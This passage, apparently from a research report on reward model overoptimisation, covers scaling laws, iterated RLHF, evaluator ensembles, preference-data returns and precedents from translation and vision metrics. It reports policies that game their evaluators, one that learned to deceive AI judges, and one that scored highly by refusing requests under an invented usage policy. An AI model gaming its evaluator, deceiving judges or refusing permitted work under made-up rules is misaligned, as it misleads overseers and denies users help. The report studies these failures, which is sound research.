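| Adversarial | The policy actively manipulates the evaluator | The policy writes text designed to mislead a judge | Neither, because the laws don't cover it |

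Regressional failures are the pure-noise case described earlier. If the evaluator's accuracy is 75%, half of a high score reflects real quality, so a response that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Higher-scoring responses are still better on average, so random error can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failures, in which the policy produces responses unlike any the evaluator was trained on, but they did not test this explanation separately.

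If they are right, the type of improvement matters for a forecast. Having several people label each comparison reduces random error and should mainly raise a, which helps however far the policy moves. Training the evaluator on stranger responses should mainly lower b. The benefit of that is small after light optimisation but becomes large as optimisation increases, because in the best-of-n law the loss grows with the square of d.

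### Overoptimisation without a separate evaluator

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO and similar methods, known as direct alignment algorithms, also suffer from overoptimisation, even though they use no separate reward model. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such algorithms and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with ones written by people.

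As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, many runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law, so the data don't show that the logarithm is right.

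The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation with one algorithm, IPO. This is consistent with the finding that policy size made little difference, because in a direct alignment algorithm the policy also serves as its own implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger evaluator. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no visible relationship between how accurately the implicit reward models ranked responses and the quality of the summaries. Penalising long summaries changed the shape of the curve but did not remove the decline.

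### Retraining the evaluator

A developer can also stop partway, collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, train a new evaluator and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies if the developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), so the k rounds together give

$$R = d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k).$$

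Retraining therefore adds b × d × ln k to the gold reward. With the earlier values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, and a total distance of 7.4, the gold reward would be 1.48 after one round, 2.50 after two, 3.10 after three and 3.53 after four. Retraining has no effect on the failures captured by a, because each new evaluator makes the same kind of error.

The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. It must also break down when k is large, because it implies that a hundred rounds, each reaching its own peak, would bring a hundred times the gain of one.

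*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds of iterated RLHF, using a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Retraining clearly helped. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive. For most methods, the gains became small after about three rounds, and every method still had some overoptimisation.

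The best method was to train each new evaluator on the comparisons from all rounds and restart the policy from its original state each time. With restarts, the distances do not accumulate across rounds, so the improvement must come from a better evaluator, which means that a or b changed between rounds. Continuing from the previous policy, as the formula assumes, worked worst. Once a policy had overoptimised in an early round, further rounds did not correct the problem. The experiment is good evidence for retraining but gives little support to the formula. Knowing whether the laboratory restarts the policy is more useful to a forecaster than knowing how many rounds it plans.

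Pooling also gave the last evaluator four times as many comparisons as the first, so part of the gain may come from the extra data. The extra data can't explain all of the gain, because evaluators trained only on the newest comparisons also beat the single-round evaluator.

### Combining several evaluators

If evaluators make different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit several at once. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared ways of combining their scores. The following example uses invented scores.

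| | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good response | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| A response that exploits one model | 4.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Taking the lowest score from several reward models favours the good response, while averaging their scores favours the exploit. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average also works. Coste and colleagues tested both methods, reversing 25% of the labels in some experiments to imitate human error. Neither method led to overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, even at n = 12,500, but a simple average did when the labels were noisy. In PPO, both methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced the gain.

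Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from real people and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained 25 reward models of each size, using five separately pretrained language models with five fine-tuning seeds each. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time.

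Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In one summarisation test with best-of-n sampling, the selected summary beat an unoptimised one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble that did not. Sharing a pretrained model is much cheaper, so a developer is more likely to have the weaker kind of ensemble.

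Even in the diverse ensembles, members shared some mistakes. Lists made up about 8% of the responses in the helpful-assistant data, but about half of the policy's responses after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, the policy instead wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, and every member of the ensemble gave these summaries high scores.

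Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as a developer averages more evaluators, the trained policy approaches the one that the evaluators' shared average judgement would produce, which fits both studies. Independent errors shrink with the square root of the number of evaluators, so going from 5 to 20 halves them, but shared errors do not shrink. Coste and colleagues added the same label noise for all five members, but random mistakes in labels give a model no consistent pattern to learn, so the members could respond to them differently. Every member can learn a consistent pattern, such as a human preference for lists.

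### Where the laws may not hold

In most of these experiments, a model serves as the gold reward, and it has faults too. In the riddle example, the gold model gave the pothole 0.55 and the correct answer, the sponge, only 0.48. Raychev and colleagues found a worse case. When one of their policies reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line, which a human reader would presumably have noticed. Gao and colleagues point out that their curves don't capture any difference between what labellers choose and what people really want. Proxy and gold models from the same family may also share errors, which would make overoptimisation look milder than it is.

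The original experiments also used GPT-3 models, which are now old. Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n part with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and responses from a more recent 4-billion-parameter policy. They found a regular relationship between the number of comparisons and the highest gold reward, but did not train a policy.

The most serious gap for alignment is that the policies of 2022 were too weak to manipulate an evaluator. Gao and colleagues expected that stronger models might do so and that the laws could then break down. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained in 2026 had already learned to write responses that deceive AI judges. If a policy discovers such a method partway through training, it could depart abruptly from the fitted curve, and earlier measurements would not predict the change.

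### Fitting the law to a new evaluator

For best-of-n sampling, a developer can estimate a and b without any training. The developer samples responses, lets the evaluator choose among them for several values of n, and scores the chosen responses with a held-out measure. Dividing the best-of-n law by d gives R/d = a − b × d, so a graph of R/d against d should be a straight line with intercept a and slope −b.

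Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example, with a = 1 and b = 0.4, gives a gold reward of 0.54 with 4 candidates and 0.625 with 12. The line through these two points gives roughly the right values of a and b. If measurement error turns the 0.54 into 0.50, the line instead gives a = 0.85 and b = 0.28, and the peak appears to be at 26 candidates instead of 12. Using 26 candidates would lose little reward, because the curve is flat near its peak and the true gold reward there is still 0.60. But the same line predicts a reward of 0.37 with 1,400 candidates, where the true value is zero. Developers should therefore take measurements at least as far as they plan to optimise.

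The held-out measure should not come from the same preference data as the evaluator. Eisenstein and colleagues saw less overoptimisation when they scored policies with a larger reward model trained on the same data than when they used a separate language model as the judge.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a best-of-n curve does not show how many nats of reinforcement learning are safe. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest possible reward for its KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. The proxy score is a better basis for comparing the methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score, the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked similar, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores and peaked at a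 higher gold reward. If the gold reward in best-of-n starts to fall at a proxy score of 1.2, a developer should begin checking the trained policy closely well before its proxy score reaches 1.2.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest another way to compare evaluators before training. The developer samples about 1,000 responses per prompt from the starting policy and scores them with both the evaluator and a gold measure. The average gold score, with each response weighted by e^(evaluator score/λ), estimates what ideal training with penalty λ would achieve. The team did not test how well this estimate predicts overoptimisation, and it is least reliable when λ is small, which is when the risk is greatest. It also misses any exploit that doesn't appear in the samples, and a long training run has many more chances to find one.

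## Estimating the return on more preference data

A developer can buy more comparisons to improve an evaluator, but a forecaster needs to know how much the extra data will improve the policy. Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved steadily after that. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. They found no simple formula for the effect of adding data.

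In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move at most K nats from its starting point, the highest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}.$$

If ln M is the smaller quantity, more comparisons help, but less and less. If K is smaller, they don't help at all.

### Where the formula comes from

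The theory treats training as a selection problem. Each possible response has a gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer learns about these rewards only by comparing M pairs of responses. When the policy chooses, each response is available with probability p. The gain is how much higher the chosen response's gold reward is, on average, than a typical response's.

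Even with perfect information, searching through more responses brings diminishing returns. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 averages 3.9, and the best of a million averages 4.9.

Aouad and colleagues prove two upper limits on the gain. The limit from K starts with a policy that knows nothing about the rewards, so its gain is zero. A standard inequality restricts how much an average can change when a distribution moves by K nats. For a bell curve, it gives

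$$\text{gain} \leq \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive number t. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K), the same limit as the √2 × d in the previous section.

The limit from M takes four steps:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. The developer has no information about any other response, so choosing one brings only the average reward.
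3. The policy therefore can't do better than the best compared response that is available. On average, at most 2pM are.
4. For any positive t, e^(t × the largest reward) is no greater than the sum of e^(t × reward) over all the candidates. Averaging this sum gives the same inequality as before, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the limit is σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Both limits apply, so the lower one is the effective limit. To show that a policy can achieve this rate of growth, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses. With 500,000 comparisons, this ranks 1,000 responses. If all of them are available and K is large enough, the best is on average 3.2σ above the mean, while the upper limit is 5.3σ. Both numbers grow as √(ln M). The result also holds for noisy comparisons, although the pattern may take more of them to appear.

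In this theory, an evaluator learns nothing from a comparison about responses outside it, whereas real evaluators generalise. Taken literally, the theory would predict no gain on new prompts, which are what the experiment below uses to test evaluators. A "response" in the theory presumably has to stand for something broader, such as a type of answer. The theory also does not account for overoptimisation. Its ideal evaluator scores each response at its expected reward, so the gain can level off but never fall.

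### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter policy. They had 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs each, and trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, used the proxies to select the best of n responses for many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward across those values.

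They fitted several curves of the form a + b × f(M) to ten versions of each proxy. The table shows the share of variation (R²) each curve accounted for in four of the ten settings they tested.

| Proxy and labels | f = √ln M | f = ln M | f = √M | f = M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
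| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact labels | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

(In the last row, the team reweighted the sampled responses to imitate ideal reinforcement learning. The other rows use best-of-n.)

The noise changed about a third of the labels, but the curve kept its shape. The results are strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M. They are much weaker evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm, because the two fitted the smallest proxy about equally well. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the square root of the logarithm fitted better, and the difference was statistically significant. The ten versions of each proxy appear to come from a single pass through the data, so they aren't ten independent tests.

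The proxies trained on 600 comparisons had data from only two prompts, and even those trained on 300,000 comparisons had data from only 1,000 prompts. Developers often collect far fewer comparisons per prompt, so the same number of comparisons would cover many more prompts. Their returns on more data could therefore be higher than this experiment suggests.

### What a larger dataset buys

As the number of comparisons M grows from 600 to 300,000, √ln M rises from 2.53 to 3.55, or 40%. Another tenfold increase, to 3 million, adds only 9%. Doubling √ln M from its value at 300,000 would mean quadrupling ln M, which would take 300,000⁴, or about 8 × 10²¹, comparisons.

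These percentages apply to √ln M, and to the gain itself only if the fitted constant a is zero. If an evaluator instead produces no gain until it has 2,000 comparisons, roughly the threshold Gao and colleagues saw, then a is negative and the same curve gives very different percentages.

| | If a is zero | If the gain starts at 2,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in gain from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons | 9% | 39% |
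| Comparisons needed to double the gain at 300,000 | 8 × 10²¹ | 160 million |

A forecaster can avoid this problem by using measured gains at two dataset sizes. Whatever a is, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons should add about 30% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000. If the gain rose from 0.4 to 1.0 over the earlier range, the next tenfold increase should add about 0.18. The plain logarithm would predict 0.22, so the choice between the two matters little.

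Most purchases of preference data increase the dataset less than tenfold. If a developer goes from 1 million to 1.5 million comparisons, the gain increases by 1.5% under the first assumption in the table and by 6% under the second. A forecaster who knows only that the dataset grew by half should barely change the forecast.

All of these figures describe the peak gold reward, so they assume that the developer stops optimising at the right point.

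### When more comparisons buy nothing

If a product shows users the best of 16 responses and gold rewards follow a bell curve, a perfect evaluator would raise the average reward by 1.77 standard deviations. If the current evaluator already raises it by 1.5, more preference data can add at most 0.27. To gain more, the developer would have to sample more responses or improve the policy that writes them.

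The formula doesn't give the exact point at which K becomes the limit, because the proofs leave the constants loose. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses uses 8 nats. If all responses are available, the upper limits mean that gains could stop after about 1,500 comparisons, while the strategy that Aouad and colleagues construct could keep improving up to about 4.5 million. In their experiment, gains continued up to 300,000 comparisons.

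A more useful approach is to measure directly whether the held-out score is still rising at the amount of optimisation the developer plans to use. If it is, K is probably the main limit, though more data may still help somewhat because real evaluators also make mistakes when comparing small numbers of responses. If the score has already peaked, better data could move the peak.

Reinforcement learning uses far more nats than best-of-n for the same improvement, so its nats can't simply replace K in this calculation. A run may use hundreds of nats and still be limited by optimisation rather than data.

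Developers may also have good reasons to keep K small. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed objective will cause a catastrophe. In their model, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. A formula for average reward that assumes a bell curve can't represent this risk.

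### Evidence from human votes

Aouad and colleagues used no human labels. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained evaluators with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using its users' votes as labels. The evaluators kept improving with more data on tests with deliberately flawed answers, but showed no such trend on tests of subjective preference.

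The team also let different versions of the evaluators choose the best of 256 responses. With the 72-billion-parameter evaluator, results on the chat benchmark Alpaca Eval peaked after 0.6 million pairs, but results on Arena Hard, another benchmark, kept improving up to 10 million. The evaluator chose shorter answers as it saw more data. Arena Hard's instructions to its AI judge favour concise answers, whereas Alpaca Eval tends to favour long ones. A forecaster could therefore judge the same extra data worthwhile or wasteful, depending on which benchmark they chose to forecast.

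### Choosing comparisons more carefully

The formula assumes that the developer chooses comparisons without using the answers to earlier ones. Active selection uses those answers, but in the theory this can't change the rate of growth, since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. It can improve the constant, because a knockout tournament finds the best of M + 1 responses with M exact comparisons, while comparing every pair covers only √(2M) responses with the same number. Real evaluators generalise, however, so active selection might help them more.

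In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter policy while continually updating its reward model. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 small networks estimated which response in each pair would be preferred. The program requested a label for the pair on which those estimates varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained conventionally on 200,000.

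The team expects 1 million labels to match the results of 1 billion, a thousandfold reduction, but this estimate extends fitted curves far beyond the data. A simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the labels and judged the policies. Part of the reduction came from updating the policy and reward model together, which helped even when the program chose pairs to label at random.

Savings in labels also look large when returns are flat. Under the square-root formula with a at zero, a method that raises the gain by 10% at 300,000 comparisons has the same effect as collecting 14 times as much data. Going from 1 million to 1 billion comparisons raises the gain by only 22%, or 87% if gains start at 2,000 comparisons. A forecaster should therefore ask how much the policy improved as well as how many labels the developer saved.

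Other attempts at active selection have had mixed results. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) gathered responses from 30 models and tried several ways of choosing pairs for an AI judge to label. The table shows the starting model's gain in average score on four tests after DPO, and the gain in RewardBench 2 score for a reward model trained on the same pairs. All scores range from 0 to 1.

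| How the pairs were chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always one large and one small Qwen model (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DeltaUCB or a similar method were better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full dataset. DeltaQwen, which uses no labels because it assumes the larger model's answer is better, produced the best policy and the worst reward model, so the reward model's benchmark score would have been a poor guide to the value of the data. Much of the policies' advantage came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat test scored by an AI judge.

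In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from actively selecting comparisons. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with an online version of DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes. Their active method chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs of responses with a large estimated difference in quality. It did not consistently beat random selection, even with GPT-5 models as judges, and each update took about 20 times as long. However, it prevented some severe losses of general ability in the weakest policy.

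These studies differ in too many ways to show why active selection worked in some and not in others. One possible reason is that Oh and colleagues didn't train a separate reward model, while Asghari and colleagues found that training one was important in their experiments. Without a direct comparison on the developer's own policy, a forecaster shouldn't assume a tenfold saving.

### Paying for better labels

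A developer can also spend the money on checking each comparison more carefully. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model, while adding checked pairs did. In a smaller experiment, filtering by AI models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human checking. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, while those with detailed guidelines, search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2. These are gains in evaluator accuracy, and the PPO plateau suggests that they may not carry over to the policy.

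Labels can also contain more information than which response won. Liu and colleagues, who compared AI judges in policy training, had their gold judge write out its reasoning. Smaller judges that learned to imitate this reasoning trained policies that the gold judge rated highly. Judges that learned to reason without seeing it did not produce such policies, nor did judges that were given written grading criteria but scored without reasoning. The extra information raised the gold score a lot but did not make the policy more helpful. The policy earned its high scores by refusing requests, inventing a usage policy that prohibited them, and declaring the refusal appropriate.

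## Using the record of earlier machine-learning metrics

Researchers relied on imperfect automatic scores long before reward models existed. In several fields, someone later checked whether systems with better scores were in fact better. A forecaster can use these checks to estimate a base rate for how often better scores meant better systems. Most of the checks predate 2025 and involve much weaker systems than today's.

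The results depended heavily on whether people only reported the score, chose systems by it, or trained systems to raise it. A translation experiment at Google included both reporting and training. It used BLEU, a score from 2002 that counts how many of a translation's word sequences also appear in a human translation. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that match, then

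$$\text{BLEU} = \text{length penalty} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Shares of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, with no length penalty, give a score of 0.49, usually written as 49. The formula does not measure meaning, so a translation that drops the word "not" scores only slightly lower.

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) had people rate English-to-French translations on a scale from 0 to 6.

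| Translator | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning on a variant of BLEU | 41.16 | 4.44 |

The switch to a neural system raised the human rating by about 0.18 for each point of BLEU. At that rate, the BLEU gain from reinforcement learning should have added another 0.14, but the rating fell by 0.02. Noise could hide a gain as small as 0.14, so the result doesn't prove that the extra BLEU brought no improvement in quality, but it does show that the earlier ratio was not a reliable way to predict quality once the team trained on BLEU.

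### Scores that people only reported

A score can be inaccurate for systems of an unfamiliar type, even when nobody trains on it. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) reports that in a 2005 Arabic-to-English translation competition, the entry that people ranked first came sixth on BLEU. In a separate comparison, BLEU greatly underrated a rule-based system relative to statistical ones. The paper recommends using BLEU to track changes to one system or to compare similar systems.

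ROUGE, a similar score for summaries, became less informative as summaries improved. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) found that ROUGE agreed with human labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained with human feedback. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found that people strongly preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of specially trained models with higher ROUGE scores. Researchers still report ROUGE, but they now often use human or AI judges as well.

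### Scores that people used to choose systems

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs, and a model's score is the share it labels correctly. For most of a decade, researchers kept the designs that scored best on the same test images, and many suspected that the designs had overfitted to those images.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether researchers had been fitting their models to the test images. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. Later gains should have shrunk on the new tests if researchers had mostly been fitting their models to the old images, but each point gained on the old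 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

Much of the fall in accuracy on the new ImageNet test may have come from how its images were selected. The test's creators chose images partly by how often human annotators agreed with the label, and noise in the measured agreement rates made the new images harder than intended. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) estimated that correcting for this reduced the fall from 11.7 points to 3.6.

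Competitions on the website Kaggle gave a similar result on a larger scale. Entrants see their scores on one set of data throughout a competition, but their scores on a hidden set decide the winner. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked whether this stability extends to data of a different kind, such as satellite images from later years. For many datasets, models fell close to a straight line once the team transformed the accuracies:

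$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data}) = \alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data}) + \beta.$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the matching position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With α = 1 and β = −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets 78% on new data, and one with 95% gets 87%. Both models are less accurate on new data, but a 5-point gain on familiar data becomes a 9-point gain on new data.

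Miller and colleagues found exceptions, with weaker relationships for some artificially corrupted images and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from different hospitals. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found real datasets where models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases by testing too narrow a selection of models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argued that many popular benchmarks lack the kind of change that would harm a model relying on the wrong features. For example, a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them fails only when the cows are somewhere else. On their account, a straight line may mean only that the new data was not a hard enough test.

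ImageNet has also become a less reliable measure of progress. When Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled its test images in 2020, the latest gains in accuracy were much smaller under the new labels than under the old ones.

Offline metrics for recommender systems have a much worse record. Companies usually score a new system on logs of past user behavior before testing it on users. In 2014, Garcin, Faltings and colleagues compared such scores with a live test on the news site swissinfo.ch. Recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy on the logs and the worst in the live test. A log records users' reactions only to what the old system showed them, so it provides little evidence of how they would react to other stories. Testing a reward model on off-policy responses has the same problem.

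The most useful figure comes from the travel site Booking.com, because it covers a series of attempts. Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, compared gains in offline performance with gains in business value for 23 changes to models. The correlation was −0.1, with a 90% interval from −0.45 to 0.27. One of their explanations is that a model can get better at producing clicks without producing more bookings.

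Offline gains do sometimes carry over to live products. Netflix offered a million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings and put two algorithms from an early stage of the contest into its product. It did not deploy the final winning combination, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work. Companies still commonly run live tests before launching a new recommender to everyone.

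### Scores that people used to choose outputs

By 2020, translation researchers had neural metrics such as BLEURT and COMET, which were trained to predict human ratings and usually matched human judgments better than BLEU did. Developers soon used them for a form of best-of-n sampling, with good early results. In 2022, Freitag and colleagues found that people preferred translations chosen with BLEURT to the model's usual output.

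This kind of selection also revealed weaknesses in the metrics. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) reports that choosing translations with COMET led to more errors in numbers and names. Retraining COMET on artificial examples of these errors did not fully solve the problem.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag repeated the exercise with a stronger translator, Gemini 1.0 Pro, in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024). They sampled 128 translations of each text and used a metric to choose one. When a metric needed a reference translation, they used the sampled translations instead. The table compares the model's usual output with translations chosen using the metric MetricX.

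| Scored by | Usual output | Chosen by MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| chrF, which counts matching strings of characters | 57.2 | 50.3 |

A developer who held out XCOMET-XXL or CometKiwi23-XXL as an independent check would have concluded that the translations had improved, but professional raters disagreed. Across six language pairs, they did not generally rate translations chosen with a single neural metric above the usual output, and they rated those chosen with MetricX significantly worse for Chinese to English. In one example, a seller says that an order has not been sent yet, but MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both favored a fluent translation that says the item is out of stock.

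Combining many metrics worked better. When translations were chosen for the best average rank across a varied set of metrics, raters scored them significantly higher than the usual output. The set included both simple word-matching metrics and neural ones, so the metrics were less likely to share the same mistakes.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection helped in earlier years because it made clumsy translations more fluent. Gemini's translations were already fluent, so selection had less room to improve them, while the same bias could still make them worse. If they are right, a base rate from weaker models will be too optimistic for stronger ones.

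### Scores that people trained on

Summarisation has one of the clearest before-and-after comparisons. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a model to imitate human summaries, then used reinforcement learning to raise its ROUGE score. People rated 100 of the resulting summaries from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
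|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.3 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.2 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone produced the highest score and the least readable summaries. But adding ROUGE to imitation training improved both the score and the ratings. Continued imitation probably kept the model close to normal language, much as a KL penalty does.

The most recent large test comes from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs competitions. In 2025, its organisers ranked systems with five automatic evaluators, then had people assess about 18 or more systems for each of 16 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 pairs. Its developers had trained it with GRPO on XCOMET-XXL and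 on an AI judge. The five automatic evaluators included a smaller version of XCOMET and the same judging method with different models.

Some of the human results are below.

| Translation from English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Best AI system, human score |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 |

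Human ratings put Shy-hunyuan-MT in a possible tie for first place in only two of the 15 language pairs, Italian and Korean. Kocmi and colleagues say that training on the metrics may explain the difference from its automatic ranking. Other systems fell similarly, and at least some of them had also used metrics in training or selection. Nobody compared Shy-hunyuan-MT with a version trained without the metrics, so we know that the automatic ranking overrated it, but not whether the training made its translations better or worse. It was still a strong system for its size (at most 20 billion parameters) and the best in its category for ten language pairs.

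The automatic ranking also worked better for some languages than others. Among the AI systems that people assessed, its Spearman correlation with the human scores was about 0.80 for English to Czech and −0.27 for English to Egyptian Arabic. Many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and Kocmi and colleagues note that some metrics don't check the language of the text they score. A metric could have this flaw and still score ordinary translations accurately.

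WMT changed its procedure in response to the limits of automatic ranking. For its 2026 competition, it planned to have people assess every system except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic results (WMT, 2026).

Results from that year suggest that the trained metrics have lost much of their advantage. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent's translation team, reproduces these results. They are measured in soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently a metric and human raters prefer one system to another. If people's ratings imply 90% confidence that system A is better and the metric's scores imply 70%, that pair counts as 0.8, which is 1 minus the difference of 0.2.

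| Evaluator | Agreement with people on whole systems | Agreement on individual passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as a judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |

chrF, a simple count of matching characters, agreed with human judgments of whole systems better than the neural metrics that had largely replaced such counts. This could be because developers now train on metrics from the COMET family and rarely on chrF, but the results don't test that explanation. AI judges lead for now, but developers have begun to train on them too, so their lead may not last.

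The ranking of metrics changes quickly. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at scoring whole translation systems but did worse than older reference-based metrics on individual passages.

### A better model of the world and no better control

The closest precedent for an accurate evaluator that trains a poor policy comes from model-based reinforcement learning for robotics-style control. An agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and a planner searches for the actions that earn the most reward according to those predictions. Researchers usually train the dynamics model to predict the next moment accurately and assume that this will improve control.

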